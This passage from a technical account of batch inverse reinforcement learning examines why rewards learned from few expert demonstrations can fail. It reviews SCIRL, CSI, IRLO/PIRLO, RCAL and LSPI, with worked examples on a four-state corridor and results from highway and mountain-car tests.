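The best evidence that SCIRL and CSI can work with few demonstrations comes from two simulated driving problems. In the first published test, from 2012, a car overtakes slower traffic on a three-lane highway. The expert optimises a reward that favours speed and penalises collisions and, less severely, leaving the road. SCIRL received n trajectories of n steps each, with n ranging from 3 to 20, so between 9 and 400 transitions. Its 729 features were one-hot, one for each combination of speed and positions. Klein and colleagues repeated every run 50 times and measured the true value of the resulting policy, averaged over all states.

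With about 100 transitions, SCIRL matched an older iterative algorithm that had full access to the model, and both performed nearly as well as the expert. A classifier trained directly on the expert's actions did worse with 400 transitions than SCIRL did with about ten.

Klein's thesis adds CSI and Relative Entropy IRL to the highway comparison. It also adds a second problem, mountain car, in which an underpowered car in a valley must back up one slope to gain enough speed to climb the other. The expert sets contained 10, 30, 100 or 300 transitions, and the two smaller sets typically lacked a complete run. All demonstrations began on the far slope with the car rolling away from the goal, so the expert never showed what to do when the car is near the goal and moving away from it. The tests, repeated 100 times, started the car anywhere and counted the steps to the goal, up to a limit of 300.

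In mountain car, SCIRL did better than the classifier and Relative Entropy IRL with 30 or more transitions. Once the data included at least one complete run, SCIRL's policy was almost as good as the expert's. CSI did better than SCIRL with 10 transitions, but with more data Klein found no significant difference between them at the 1% level. On the highway, CSI did significantly better than SCIRL with 49 or more transitions, though the gap was so small that Klein had to enlarge the plot to show it. In both problems, SCIRL and CSI used their heuristics to infer rewards from expert transitions alone, whereas Relative Entropy IRL also received random data (5,000 transitions in mountain car and 1,000 on the highway).

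These results are good evidence for the heuristics, at least in problems where most mistakes can be corrected. They do not show that a handful of expert transitions is enough for the whole task, because Klein gave the second stage far more information than the first. In mountain car, LSPI computed the policies for SCIRL and Relative Entropy IRL from the same 5,000 random transitions, which started at uniformly chosen points and so covered the region the expert never visited. On the highway, Klein computed the optimal policies by dynamic programming with the true dynamics. SCIRL's one-hot reward gives no information about a highway state that is missing from the demonstrations, just as it gave none about state 1 of the corridor. The agent could act well in such a state because the planner could use the true dynamics to find actions that led back to states with a high reward.

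The comparison with the classifier is uneven for the same reason. The classifier had only the demonstrations, while the policies based on learned rewards also used the random transitions or the true model. Part of SCIRL's lead over direct imitation may therefore come from knowledge of the dynamics that was not used to infer the reward. Klein treats optimising the reward as a separate problem and names it as the main obstacle to applying these algorithms in practice.

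## Why the recovered reward fails when expert data are scarce

An IRL algorithm can work as designed and still return a bad reward. When demonstrations are few, the cause is usually one of four gaps in the data. The sample may be too small to estimate the expert's feature expectations. The recordings may stop before the expert reaches the goal. Some states may never appear. The data may also not show what would have happened if the expert had taken other actions. More demonstrations reduce sampling error and eventually include rare states, but they do not help if every recording stops at the same point or if the expert never makes a mistake.

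### Sampling error in the feature expectations

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved how many demonstrations are enough to limit sampling error. Like SCIRL, their method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Each of the k features lies between 0 and 1, and the absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. Two policies with similar feature expectations then have similar returns under every such reward, so the algorithm looks for a policy that matches the expert's feature expectation and does not need the true weights.

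1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectation.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the optimal policy for those weights, add it to the list and return to step 2.

A suitable random mixture of the policies on the list then has a true return within ε of the expert's. In practice the learner has only an average over m recorded trajectories in place of the expert's exact feature expectation. Abbeel and Ng show that the guarantee still holds with probability at least 1 − δ if

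m ≥ 2k / (ε(1 − γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The proof applies Hoeffding's inequality to each feature separately. The inequality limits how much an average of independent, bounded samples is likely to differ from its true mean. Adding up the k features' probabilities of exceeding this limit gives the logarithm. The factor of k in front appears because small errors in many features can combine into a large error in the return.

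The corridor has four one-hot features. With γ = 0.9, δ = 0.05 and ε = 1, a tenth of the highest possible return, the formula gives 800 × log 160, or about 4,060 trajectories. Since the corridor's expert is deterministic, all of them would be identical and one would be enough. The bound has to hold for every expert and environment, so it is a poor guide to the number needed in any particular case. In Abbeel and Ng's test, on a 128 × 128 grid with 64 features where 30% of moves failed, a few trajectories were enough to approach the expert's performance. Even fewer were enough when the algorithm was given in advance the features that carried any reward. The bound also grows with the number of features, k, so an engineer who can rule out irrelevant features needs fewer demonstrations.

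The larger difficulty for a batch learner is that the bound covers only the number of demonstrations. Step 4 requires an optimal policy for each candidate reward, and the algorithm must then compute that policy's feature expectation. Both need the transition probabilities or a simulator. Abbeel and Ng used an exact solver in the grid test and did not rely on the demonstrations to learn the dynamics. A batch learner with only 4,060 trajectories would have a good estimate of what the expert does but no guarantee about anything else. The theorem also applies only to the policy, so the reward weights may be wrong even when the policy is good.

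### Demonstrations that stop too early

A feature expectation is a sum over an infinite future, but every recording ends. Abbeel and Ng show that cutting the sum off after log(ε(1 − γ))/log γ steps adds an error of at most ε. With the same values for the corridor, that is 22 steps, and D_E has three. A recording of H steps leaves out a fraction γ^H of the discounted future, which is 73% for three steps and 81% for two. This error is a bias, so averaging a thousand two-step recordings would still leave out 81%.

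Suppose the corridor demonstration loses its last transition, so that only (2, R, 3) and (3, R, 4) remain. SCIRL's expert-only heuristic adds up the features of the states in which it has a recorded action, so the estimates are now

- μ(2, R) = (0, 1, 0.9, 0)
- μ(3, R) = (0, 0, 1, 0)

Both steps still fall short of the required margin. The weights are therefore 0.1/2 times the sum of the two vectors, which gives state rewards of (0, 0.05, 0.095, 0). The goal appears in the data only as the end state of the last transition, and its reward stays at zero.

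Under this reward, moving back and forth between states 2 and 3 is worth 0.713 from state 2, while going right and staying in state 4 is worth only 0.136. The optimal policy therefore alternates between states 2 and 3, never reaches the goal, and earns a true return of 0 instead of 8.1. It would leave state 4 even if the agent started there. Because the optimisation was perfect, the whole loss comes from error in the reward. With the third transition included, the same algorithm produced a reward whose optimal policy was correct in every state.

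The right way to repair this depends on why the recording stopped. If the learner counts the final state once, the reward for state 4 rises to 0.0855, which is still below the 0.095 for state 3. The optimal policy then alternates between those two states and earns 4.26, about half the expert's return. If the engineer knows that the recording stopped because the task was complete, the learner can assume that the expert would have stayed in state 4 forever. The reward for state 4 then becomes 0.855, and the optimal policy goes right and stays there. The learner can't determine from the two transitions alone which treatment is correct. Klein's mountain-car results fit this pattern, since SCIRL came close to the expert once the data included at least one complete run.

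### States and actions that the data lack

A state that the expert reaches in a fraction p of episodes is absent from all m demonstrations with probability (1 − p)^m. With ten demonstrations, a state that the expert reaches in one episode out of ten is missing about 35% of the time. The learner would need 299 demonstrations to bring the risk of missing a state reached in one episode out of a hundred below 5%. States that the expert never reaches, like state 1 of the corridor, are missing no matter how many demonstrations there are.

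Missing actions are harder to notice because the expert's path can look completely covered. To find out how much they matter, we need to look at all the rewards consistent with the data, not just the one a particular algorithm selects.

### The feasible reward set under partial coverage

The feasible reward set contains every reward under which the expert's policy is optimal. The original definition requires the expert's action to be optimal in every state, including states that the expert never reaches. Lazzati and colleagues argue that this is the wrong target for a batch learner, which cannot discover what the expert would do in those states. They require only that the expert's policy earn the highest possible return from the states in which episodes start.

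For corridor rewards of the form (x, 0, 0, 1), the original definition allows x up to 0.81 and the new one allows x up to 0.9. These are the limits worked out earlier for state 1. The new set requires less data, but it gives no guarantee for an agent that starts in state 1.

Even the new set is out of reach if some actions are missing from the data, because it depends on where those actions lead. Unlimited recordings from the same two policies would not help. Lazzati and colleagues therefore define two sets that a batch learner can estimate:

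- The sub-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under *every* transition model that agrees with the data.
- The super-feasible set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under *at least one* such model.

The true feasible set always lies between these two sets. Lazzati and colleagues prove that no learner can find a tighter pair from data with the same coverage, and that the two sets are equal when the data cover every state and action.

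### IRLO and PIRLO

IRLO (inverse reinforcement learning for offline data) estimates both sets from the observed data. It takes the expert's states and actions from D_E. It then counts how often each state-action pair in D_N led to each next state, uses these frequencies as transition probabilities, and allows any outcome for pairs that never occur in D_N.

Both sets contain infinitely many rewards, so the algorithm tests one candidate reward at a time. It works backwards from the end of the episode and computes an upper and a lower limit for every Q-value by assuming that each unseen action leads to the best or the worst possible next state. The candidate belongs to the sub-feasible set if the expert's action is still optimal when the alternatives turn out as well as possible.

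IRLO treats its estimated probabilities as exact, so with limited data it can classify a reward as certain when it isn't. PIRLO, the pessimistic version, adds a margin of error to each estimate, which shrinks as the counts grow. A reward enters PIRLO's inner set only if it passes under every model within the margins, and leaves the outer set only if it fails under all of them. As a result, with probability at least 1 − δ, the inner set contains only feasible rewards and the outer set contains all of them. Lazzati and colleagues call this inclusion monotonicity. An empty inner set and an outer set of every reward would satisfy it trivially, so they also require both estimates to approach their targets as data accumulate.

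PIRLO keeps the test fast by comparing the lowest value of the expert's action with the highest value of each alternative, even if the two values come from different transition models. This makes the inner set somewhat smaller than necessary and the outer set somewhat larger, but the guarantee still holds.

The two data sets play quite different parts in the sample bounds. For a deterministic expert, the number of demonstrations required is of the order of

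log(1/δ) / log(1/(1 − ρ))

where ρ is the probability of the rarest state that the expert visits. This is the calculation that gave 299 above, and the accuracy ε does not enter into it. One look at a deterministic expert in each state is enough, and a second adds nothing. Accuracy depends on D_N instead. The leading term in the number of trajectories that IRLO needs from it is of the order of

H³Z/ε² × log(1/δ) × (log(1/δ) + S_max)

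Here H is the length of an episode, Z is the number of combinations of state, action and time step that the non-expert policy can reach, and S_max is the largest number of states it can reach at any one step. PIRLO's bound has a further term that grows with H⁶ and with one over the smallest probability that the non-expert policy takes a step the expert would take. Doubling H multiplies that term by at least 64. These are upper bounds, and Lazzati and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could need less data.

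### What one deterministic expert cannot reveal

IRL is often presented as something that one can do with demonstrations alone. Lazzati and colleagues include a section called "A Bitter Lesson" on what happens in that case. They prove that if all the data come from one deterministic expert, every reward in the sub-feasible set satisfies

r(s, expert's action) ≥ r(s, any other action)

in every state that the expert visits. The reason is simple. The learner has never seen the other action, so it can't rule out that this action leads to the same next state as the expert's. If it did, the two would differ only in their immediate reward, and the expert's would have to be at least as high.

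This limit pushes IRL towards cloning when there are only expert data, but it applies only to rewards that the data can establish with certainty. An algorithm such as SCIRL may still return a different and possibly good reward, but it then relies on assumptions that the data cannot confirm.

The corridor's true reward satisfies the inequality because it is the same for both actions, but expert data alone cannot certify this. The learner cannot rule out that L in state 2 leads straight to the goal, in which case L would be worth 9 and R only 8.1. If the reward depends only on the state, the certain rewards are exactly those that assign equal reward to states 3 and 4 and no more than that to states 1 and 2, so none of them rewards the goal more than every other state.

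A companion result shows that if the learner knows where one non-expert action leads, and this differs from where the expert's action leads, then the sub-feasible set contains a reward that is higher for the non-expert action. For example, suppose the reward is 1 for going right in states 3 and 4, 0.5 for going left (L) in state 2, and 0 otherwise. Going right from state 2 is worth 9. As long as L might lead directly to state 3, it could be worth 0.5 + 9 = 9.5, and the expert's choice might be wrong. Once the learner has seen the transition (2, L, 1), it knows that L is followed by at least one more step without reward, so L is worth at most 0.5 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.6. The expert's choice is then certainly optimal, even though it gives up the immediate 0.5.

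The table shows the result of the same reasoning for five rewards that depend only on the state. "Certain" means that the reward is in the sub-feasible set, "excluded" means that it is outside the super-feasible set, and "undecided" means that it is in the super-feasible set but not in the sub-feasible set. Lazzati and colleagues work with episodes of fixed length, but their definitions also apply to the corridor.

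| Rewards in states 1 to 4 | Three expert transitions | With (2, L, 1) added | All eight transitions | True return of its optimal policy from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0, 1), the true reward | undecided | certain | certain | 8.1 |
| (0.85, 0, 0, 1) | undecided | undecided | certain | 8.1 |
| (1, 0, 0, 1) | undecided | undecided | excluded | 0 |
| (0, 0.05, 0.095, 0), from the cut-off data | undecided | undecided | excluded | 0 |
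| (1, 1, 1, 1) | certain | certain | certain | 0 to 8.1 |

A single recorded mistake is enough to certify the true reward. Another, (3, L, 2), would be enough to rule out the reward that SCIRL inferred from the cut-off demonstration, because it shows that an agent maximising that reward would turn back in state 3, where the expert went right. Lazzati and colleagues suggest using PIRLO to check rewards from other algorithms in this way, and they tried it on highway driving data.

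Even with full coverage, the constant reward and the reward with 0.85 in state 1 are still problems, because both remain certain. The learner can learn from non-expert transitions where every action leads, but not what the expert would have done in a state the expert never entered.

### Grading rewards by the expert's shortfall

Membership of the feasible set is all or nothing. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, illustrate the drawback with an expert who chooses a muffin over a cake or a soup. One candidate reward gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another gives the muffin 0, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Neither makes the muffin optimal, so the feasible set excludes both, but the first is obviously a better guess at the expert's tastes. The 2025 framework grades a reward by how far the expert falls short of the best possible return under it:

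noncompatibility(r) = J(optimal policy for r) − J(expert), with both returns computed under r

The scores in the example are 0.01 and 1, and the feasible set consists of the rewards that score 0. A user picks a threshold Δ and accepts every reward that scores at most Δ.

Grading also makes the problem less sensitive to rare expert actions. Consider a one-step task with a large number S of equally likely starting states, where the reward is θ for the first of two actions and 0 for the second. If the expert always takes the first action, any θ from 0 to 1 is feasible. If the expert takes the second action in just one state, only θ = 0 is feasible. To find the exact feasible set, a learner must therefore check the expert's action in every state, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that this remains true even when known features describe the rewards and dynamics. But the single exception raises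 the score of a positive θ by only θ/S, so a learner that tolerates a small error can ignore it.

In the batch setting, actions missing from the data make the score uncertain, so the 2025 paper again replaces it with a best and a worst case. Its algorithm, CATY-OFF-IRL, estimates the expert's return under the candidate reward by averaging over the demonstrations, then finds the highest and lowest optimal returns that the unseen transitions would allow. Checking a single reward takes on the order of H²/ε² × log(1/δ) demonstrations. Guaranteeing the result for all rewards at once multiplies this by roughly the episode length times the number of states times the number of actions.

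A threshold above zero admits rewards that a strict test would reject for lack of data, but it doesn't replace the missing data. In the corridor, with expert data alone, the true reward has a worst-case score of 0.9 because L might jump to the goal. The reward (1, 0, 0, 1) has the same worst-case score, but its optimal policy goes left, stays in state 1 and loses the full 8.1. Any threshold loose enough to accept the true reward therefore accepts this one too. Once the learner sees the transition (2, L, 1), which shows where L leads, the true reward scores 0 and the other still scores 0.9, so a threshold below 0.9 accepts the true reward and rejects the other.

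The score also depends on the reward's scale. The reward from the cut-off demonstration scores 0.58 as SCIRL returned it, but 6.1 when multiplied so that its highest value is 1. Both versions have the same optimal policy, so scores are comparable only between rewards on a common scale.

### Several demonstrators with known shortcomings

Everything so far assumes an optimal expert, or at least treats the expert as the standard. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*. Their learner has data from several imperfect demonstrators, each with a declared limit on how far their return falls short of the best possible. The learner keeps only the rewards under which every demonstrator's shortfall is within the declared limit. When the dynamics are known, these conditions are linear inequalities, so a linear program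 can search the remaining rewards.

Suppose a trainee in the corridor starts in state 2, steps left once by mistake and then goes right to the goal. The trainee's true return is 6.561, which is 1.539 less than the expert's. With rewards of the form (x, 0, 0, 1), the expert's behaviour requires x to be at most 0.9. If we specify that the trainee loses at most 1.539, x must also be at least 0, because any penalty in state 1 would make the trainee lose more than that. A looser limit of 3 would allow x to be as low as −1.62, while a limit of 1 would exclude the true reward. The limits therefore have to be valid and reasonably tight.

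Kim and colleagues prove that adding a demonstrator never enlarges the set of remaining rewards. The set becomes strictly smaller if the new demonstrator spends enough time in unfamiliar states and actions and has a low enough declared limit on their shortfall. They also give two conditions under which the remaining rewards make the truly optimal policy nearly optimal. The first is that some mixture of the demonstrators behaves almost like an optimal expert and has a small declared shortfall. The second is that every seriously wrong reward is ruled out by at least one demonstrator's limit. This can happen even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided different people are good at different parts of the task.

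One test used a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew the right action at only one portal. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, the optimal policy's average shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043. With a maximum entropy method that pooled the same data, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. In a second test, five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a small language model learned to score responses. It scored the correct response higher than a nearly correct one 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five.

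The grid result supports the idea that complementary partial experts can replace a complete one. However, the experiment measures the expert's shortfall under the *learned* reward, which would be zero if that reward were constant. Kim and colleagues guard against this by choosing the reward that best separates the demonstrators from a much worse baseline policy, but the figures still don't measure losses in true return. The language-model test is also limited, because it ranks responses without training a policy on the learned scores.

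Experts who face different conditions can narrow the choice of reward further. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) study two experts who share a reward but have different dynamics or discount factors. They give a test for whether the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant, based on the rank of a matrix built from the transition probabilities. The corridor passes the version of this test for experts who differ only in their discount factors. But the result assumes that the experts follow softmax policies and that the learner knows their exact action probabilities in every state, which a few deterministic demonstrations cannot provide. And no number of experts can determine the reward up to a constant when the state includes something that evolves independently of the agent,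 such as the weather or a market price.

### Which assumptions a practitioner could meet

The easiest condition to meet is a complete recording. An engineer can let each demonstration run until the task is finished and note why it ended. If the expert holds a final position, a few extra seconds of recording would prevent the failure in the cut-off corridor.

Assuming that the reward is linear in known features is also reasonable if the features are rich enough. Abbeel and Ng show that the guarantee weakens gradually when the true reward does not quite fit the features. Adding features makes a good fit more likely but increases the number of demonstrations needed for the guarantee.

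Assuming known dynamics is realistic for board games, simulated vehicles and some industrial machines, but less so for patients or road traffic, where D_N has to substitute for that knowledge. IRLO and PIRLO assume that the non-expert policy sometimes takes the expert's actions in the expert's states, although Lazzati and colleagues note that pooling D_E with D_N would make this assumption unnecessary. To remove the ambiguity about L, D_N must also contain the actions that the expert rejected. A robot in a safe enclosure can try these at random, but a hospital can't do so with patients, so its records will lack the treatments that every doctor knows to avoid.

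The guarantees for IRLO, PIRLO and CATY-OFF-IRL also require the number of states to be small enough to count, which is true of few practical problems. Lazzati and colleagues leave larger batch problems to future work because their definition of coverage does not extend to those problems.

Each limit on suboptimality is an amount of return under the true reward, which is what the learner is trying to find. Most organisations have some idea of who their better operators are, but a ranking is not enough to set the limits. An engineer could set them if the return were measurable after the fact, as with the time taken to finish a course. Otherwise, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while watching performance on a validation task. A batch learner would first need a way to measure that performance without running the policy.

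## Computing a policy from the learned reward, and what random transitions add

An inferred reward scores one step at a time. To get a policy from it, the learner must still work out which sequences of steps collect the most reward, and in the batch setting it can use only recorded transitions. The main experiments with SCIRL and CSI made this easy by giving the planner the true dynamics or thousands of random transitions. With only a few demonstrations, planning can fail even under a good reward, because the algorithm has to estimate the value of actions that don't appear in the data.

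### Least-squares policy iteration

*Least-Squares Policy Iteration* (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2003) presents LSPI, a method for problems where the learner has samples but no model of the environment. Each sample (s, a, r, s′) contains a state, an action, the reward received and the next state. In IRL the data don't include r, so the learner computes it for each transition using the inferred reward. The samples may come from any policy, so demonstrations and random transitions can go into the same data set.

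The algorithm alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

1. Start with any policy π.
2. Estimate the Q-function of π from the samples.
3. Switch to the greedy policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated Q-value in each state.
4. Return to step 2 with the new policy, and stop when the estimate no longer changes.

Step 2 is a regression. LSPI approximates Q(s, a) by w·ψ(s, a), where ψ(s, a) is a list of basis functions that the user has chosen, and finds the weights w that solve

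Σ ψ(s, a) [ψ(s, a) − γψ(s′, π(s′))]ᵀ w = Σ ψ(s, a) r

with both sums running over all the samples. These are the equations of LSTD-μ with the reward in place of the reward features. If every state-action pair has its own basis function, they simply require the Q-value of each recorded pair to equal the average of r + γQ(s′, π(s′)) over the records of that pair. The policy enters only through the next action π(s′), so the learner can use the same samples in every round.

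One could instead choose the weights that minimize the difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation. This requires two independent next states for each recorded state-action pair, and Lagoudakis and Parr point out that such samples are virtually impossible to get without a simulator.

One of their test problems, which closely resembles the corridor, has four states in a row. The actions L and R work 90% of the time and otherwise move the agent the opposite way. The reward is 1 in the two middle states. Using about 25 or more steps of random actions, and representing each action's Q-values as a quadratic function of the state's number, LSPI typically found the optimal policy in four or five rounds. In a run with 50 samples, the estimated Q-values were well off but still ranked the actions correctly, and the greedy step uses only that ranking.

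If every estimated Q-value stays within ε of the correct value for the policy being evaluated, the estimates are guaranteed to eventually come within 2γε/(1 − γ)² of the optimal Q-function. This condition must hold for all state-action pairs, including those missing from the data. For γ = 0.9, the bound is 180ε. No Q-value in the corridor exceeds 10, so the bound is informative only if ε is below about 0.056.

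### What happens to untried actions

A state-action pair that is missing from the data adds nothing to either sum. If that pair has its own basis function, the equations have no unique solution, as with LSTD-μ. Lagoudakis and Parr suggest the same fix, which is to add a small constant to the diagonal. The untried action then gets a Q-value of 0, regardless of what it would actually do.

When several states share basis functions, LSPI replaces this zero with an extrapolated value. In their experiments, Lagoudakis and Parr give each action its own copy of the same functions of the state. If an action appears in the data for only some states, LSPI fits the action's weights to those states and uses them to compute its value in all the others. An action that never appears in the data keeps the value 0 in every state.

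The greedy step then picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state, even if that action is untried and its value is too high. In the next round, the regression uses this overestimate as Q(s′, π(s′)) for every transition into the state, which spreads the error backwards to states where the data were adequate. An agent that could act would try the action, get a lower return than estimated and correct the value, but a batch learner can't collect new data.

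### How a constant can change the batch policy

Adding a constant to the reward is enough to cause this failure in the corridor. Suppose the learner has only D_E, with CSI's reward of 0.1 for each of the three expert steps, and a separate basis function for each state-action pair. LSPI starts with the policy that goes right everywhere. The recorded step from state 4 leads back to state 4, so Q(4, R) = 0.1 + 0.9 × Q(4, R), which gives Q(4, R) = 1. The values for R in states 3 and 2 are also 0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1. The five pairs missing from D_E have the value 0, so LSPI picks R in states 2 to 4, as the expert does, and stops.

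Subtracting 0.2 from every reward lowers the return of every policy by 0.2/(1 − γ) = 2, so the optimal policy stays the same. (In tasks where an episode can end early, a constant also changes how much the agent gains by ending it.) Each expert step now earns −0.1, and the first round gives R a value of −1 in states 2 to 4. The untried L still has the value 0, so the greedy policy switches to L in all three states. In the second round, the recorded transitions lead to states where the policy takes L, with its default value of 0. The estimates for R therefore rise to −0.1, which is still below 0, and LSPI stops. An agent that starts in state 2 and follows this policy never reaches state 4, and it loses the full true return of 8.1.

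CSI's expert-only heuristic cannot prevent this. It assigns a low reward to L in the recorded states, but LSPI can use a reward only as part of a complete sample, and the data contain no next state for taking L there.

Adding the five missing transitions solves the problem. The table shows the rewards CSI computes from all eight transitions, the same rewards after the shift, and LSPI's final Q-values in each case.

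| State and action | CSI reward | Shifted reward | Q-value, expert steps only, original reward | Q-value, expert steps only, shifted reward | Q-value, all eight transitions, shifted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, L | 0 | −0.2 | 0 (default) | 0 (default) | −2 |
| 1, R | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0 (default) | 0 (default) | −2 |
| 2, L | 0 | −0.2 | 0 (default) | 0 (default) | −2 |
| 2, R | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | −1 |
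| 3, L | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0 (default) | 0 (default) | −2 |
| 3, R | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | −1 |
| 4, L | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0 (default) | 0 (default) | −2 |
| 4, R | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 | −1 |

With complete data, every value is 2 lower than without the shift. R again has the highest value in states 2 to 4, and the tie in state 1 under CSI's reward remains.

All five additional transitions are necessary because, when rewards are negative, the default value of 0 makes any action missing from the data look attractive. Without a record of L in state 2, 3 or 4, L looks better than R in that state. The two transitions from state 1 matter even though an agent that starts in state 2 and goes right never visits state 1. If either is missing, state 1 has an action worth 0, so going left from state 2 is worth −0.2 + 0.9 × 0 = −0.2, which is higher than −1.

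Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) explain this effect for neural networks in *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*. A network's Q-value estimates start near zero. Adding a constant b to the reward moves the correct Q-values by b/(1 − γ) but does not change these starting estimates, so it is equivalent to keeping the original reward and starting the estimates at −b/(1 − γ). In the corridor, subtracting 0.2 from the reward is like starting every untried action at a value of 2 under the original reward, where the best recorded action is worth 1. Sun and colleagues use negative shifts to make an online agent explore and positive shifts to make an offline learner conservative, and they report that positive shifts improved several existing offline algorithms. Conservative Q-learning, one of the methods they build on, lowers the values of untried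 actions more directly, by training the Q-function to give high values to actions in the data and low values to actions drawn from, for example, a uniform distribution.

Demonstrations do not determine the constant, so the sign of the learned reward depends on the IRL method. In the corridor, SCIRL's expert-only heuristic gave rewards of zero or more, which suit a default of 0. The log-probability rewards of van der Laan and colleagues are never positive before normalisation, so LSPI with only expert data would prefer actions the expert did not take. Potential-based shaping can cause a similar problem. The shaped reward from the start of this account is 0 for every step to the right, so LSPI gives R and L equal values in every state when it uses D_E alone.

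Adding a positive constant to the reward is safer but does not replace missing data. Suppose the learner adds 0.2 to the CSI reward, and its only non-expert transition is (1, L, 1). Staying in state 1 is then worth 2, while the untried action R is worth 0, so an agent that starts in state 1 never leaves. Pessimism keeps the policy close to recorded behaviour, which helps if the data include the right action.

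### RCAL: using the transitions while training the classifier

Since the second stage is so fragile, one might try to avoid it. Piot and colleagues proposed a way to do so in 2014 with RCAL (reward-regularized classification for apprenticeship learning). RCAL trains a classifier on the expert's actions and returns the classifier's own policy, but it uses all the available transitions, D_P, to decide which scores are plausible. It minimises

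(1/N) Σᵢ { maxₐ [ q(sᵢ, a) + L(sᵢ, a) ] − q(sᵢ, aᵢ) } + (λ/N_P) Σⱼ | q(sⱼ, aⱼ) − γ maxₐ q(s′ⱼ, a) |

The first sum is the large-margin loss over the N expert steps, the same kind of loss that SCIRL uses. The second sum is over the N_P transitions in D_P, which include the expert's own. The expression between the bars is the reward that CSI computes from a trained classifier. RCAL computes it during training and penalises its size, because Piot and colleagues assume that the true reward is zero almost everywhere. Training therefore favours classifier scores that imply few nonzero rewards.

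To see what the additional transitions contribute in the corridor, we give each state-action pair its own score and set λ to 0.1, the value Piot and colleagues use. With D_E alone, scores of 0 for R and −1 for L in states 2 to 4 satisfy every margin and imply zero reward for every recorded step. The penalty is therefore zero and cannot influence the choice in state 1.

With all eight transitions, those scores would imply penalties for going left, and RCAL finds different scores that give a lower objective value. At the minimum, the implied reward is 0.65 for choosing R in state 4 and exactly zero for the other seven pairs. Placing the reward at the end of the expert's path separates R from L with the least reward, because the agent collects it again at every later step. The scores for R in states 1 to 4 are 4.74, 5.26, 5.85 and 6.50, and those for L are 4.26, 4.26, 4.74 and 5.26. RCAL therefore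 also goes right in state 1, where CSI's scores were tied. RCAL could adjust its scores using the non-expert transitions, which CSI used only after its scores were fixed.

This success depends on the assumption that rewards are rare. A reward of 0.85 in state 1 is also consistent with everything the expert did, and RCAL leaves it out only because it is not needed to explain the demonstrations. In a task with rewards at many steps, this preference for sparse rewards could make RCAL learn the wrong reward.

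When transitions are random, the penalty can also be positive where the implied reward is zero on average, because it averages absolute values over single next states. This is the same doubled-sample problem as before. The objective is also not convex. Piot and colleagues minimise it by boosting, which builds the score function as a weighted sum of small classification trees. This method is not guaranteed to find the global minimum, but the user does not have to choose any basis functions.

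### Highway and Garnet tests, with and without random trajectories

Piot and colleagues compared RCAL with a boosted classifier (RCAL with λ = 0), SCIRL and Relative Entropy IRL. For the last two, LSPI computed a policy from the learned reward. They used the three-lane highway simulator from the SCIRL experiments. Each data set contained five expert trajectories from uniformly chosen starting states, and they varied the trajectory length up to several hundred steps. They measured the share of the expert's true value that each policy lost, averaged over all states and over 100 data sets for each length.

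In the first condition, the expert's transitions were the only data. LSPI failed to converge, and Piot and colleagues concluded that IRL was not effective in this setting. RCAL did better than the plain classifier, even though its penalty could use only expert transitions.

In the second condition, Piot and colleagues added 100 trajectories of ten uniformly random actions, also from uniformly chosen starting states. LSPI now reached a good policy. SCIRL and RCAL performed about equally well, although RCAL needed shorter demonstrations to reach its best level, and both performed far better than the plain classifier. The random set has only 1,000 transitions, fewer than there are in five expert trajectories of more than 200 steps each. LSPI had therefore probably lacked records of other actions and of states away from the expert's path, rather than a larger number of transitions.

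This is the clearest published evidence that random transitions can make the second stage succeed. If SCIRL used its expert-only heuristic, as it did in the earlier highway tests, its rewards were the same in both conditions and the whole improvement came from LSPI. Relative Entropy IRL is a less clear case because, without random trajectories, it also had no non-expert data to compare with the expert data, so its failure may have started with a poor reward.

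The second test used structured Garnets, which are randomly generated decision problems. Each has up to 100,000 states, arranged in a grid of two to five dimensions, and up to ten actions, each of which leads to a cluster of neighbouring states. A randomly chosen tenth of the states carry a reward of 1. Piot and colleagues generated 100 of these problems and, for each, drew 100 expert data sets of one trajectory.

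| Test | Expert transitions only | With 100 random trajectories of ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Highway | LSPI fails to converge; RCAL beats the plain classifier | LSPI reaches a good policy; SCIRL and RCAL perform about equally |
| Structured Garnets | LSPI works on some small problems and fails on large ones; RCAL is slightly ahead of the plain classifier | RCAL is clearly ahead of every other method |

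On the Garnets, SCIRL still performed worse than RCAL when given the random trajectories, probably because 1,000 transitions can cover at most 1% of the 100,000 states. The basis functions for LSPI may also have been unsuitable, as Piot and colleagues suspect for the first condition. RCAL's lead is also partly due to the design of the test, since only a tenth of the states have a reward and RCAL's penalty is suited to such rewards.

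IRL can learn a poor reward even when it has random data. *Truly Batch Model-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning about Multiple Intentions* (Ramponi, Likmeta and colleagues, 2020) compared several IRL methods in a continuous gridworld. With transitions from a uniformly random policy, Relative Entropy IRL recovered rewards that led to significantly suboptimal policies, and CSI did worse. Ramponi and colleagues trained the final policies with a policy-gradient method that collects its own trajectories, so a shortage of data at that stage cannot explain these results.

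Ramponi and colleagues' own method, Σ-GIRL, came close to the expert's true reward weights with about 30 demonstrations and no random data. It searches for weights under which a small change in the expert's policy would not improve the return, and it allows for uncertainty in the estimated effect of that change. However, it assumes that the expert's actions vary smoothly and at random, and those of the corridor's expert do not. Ramponi and colleagues also object that collecting random transitions partly violates the rule against interaction.

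### Which random transitions help

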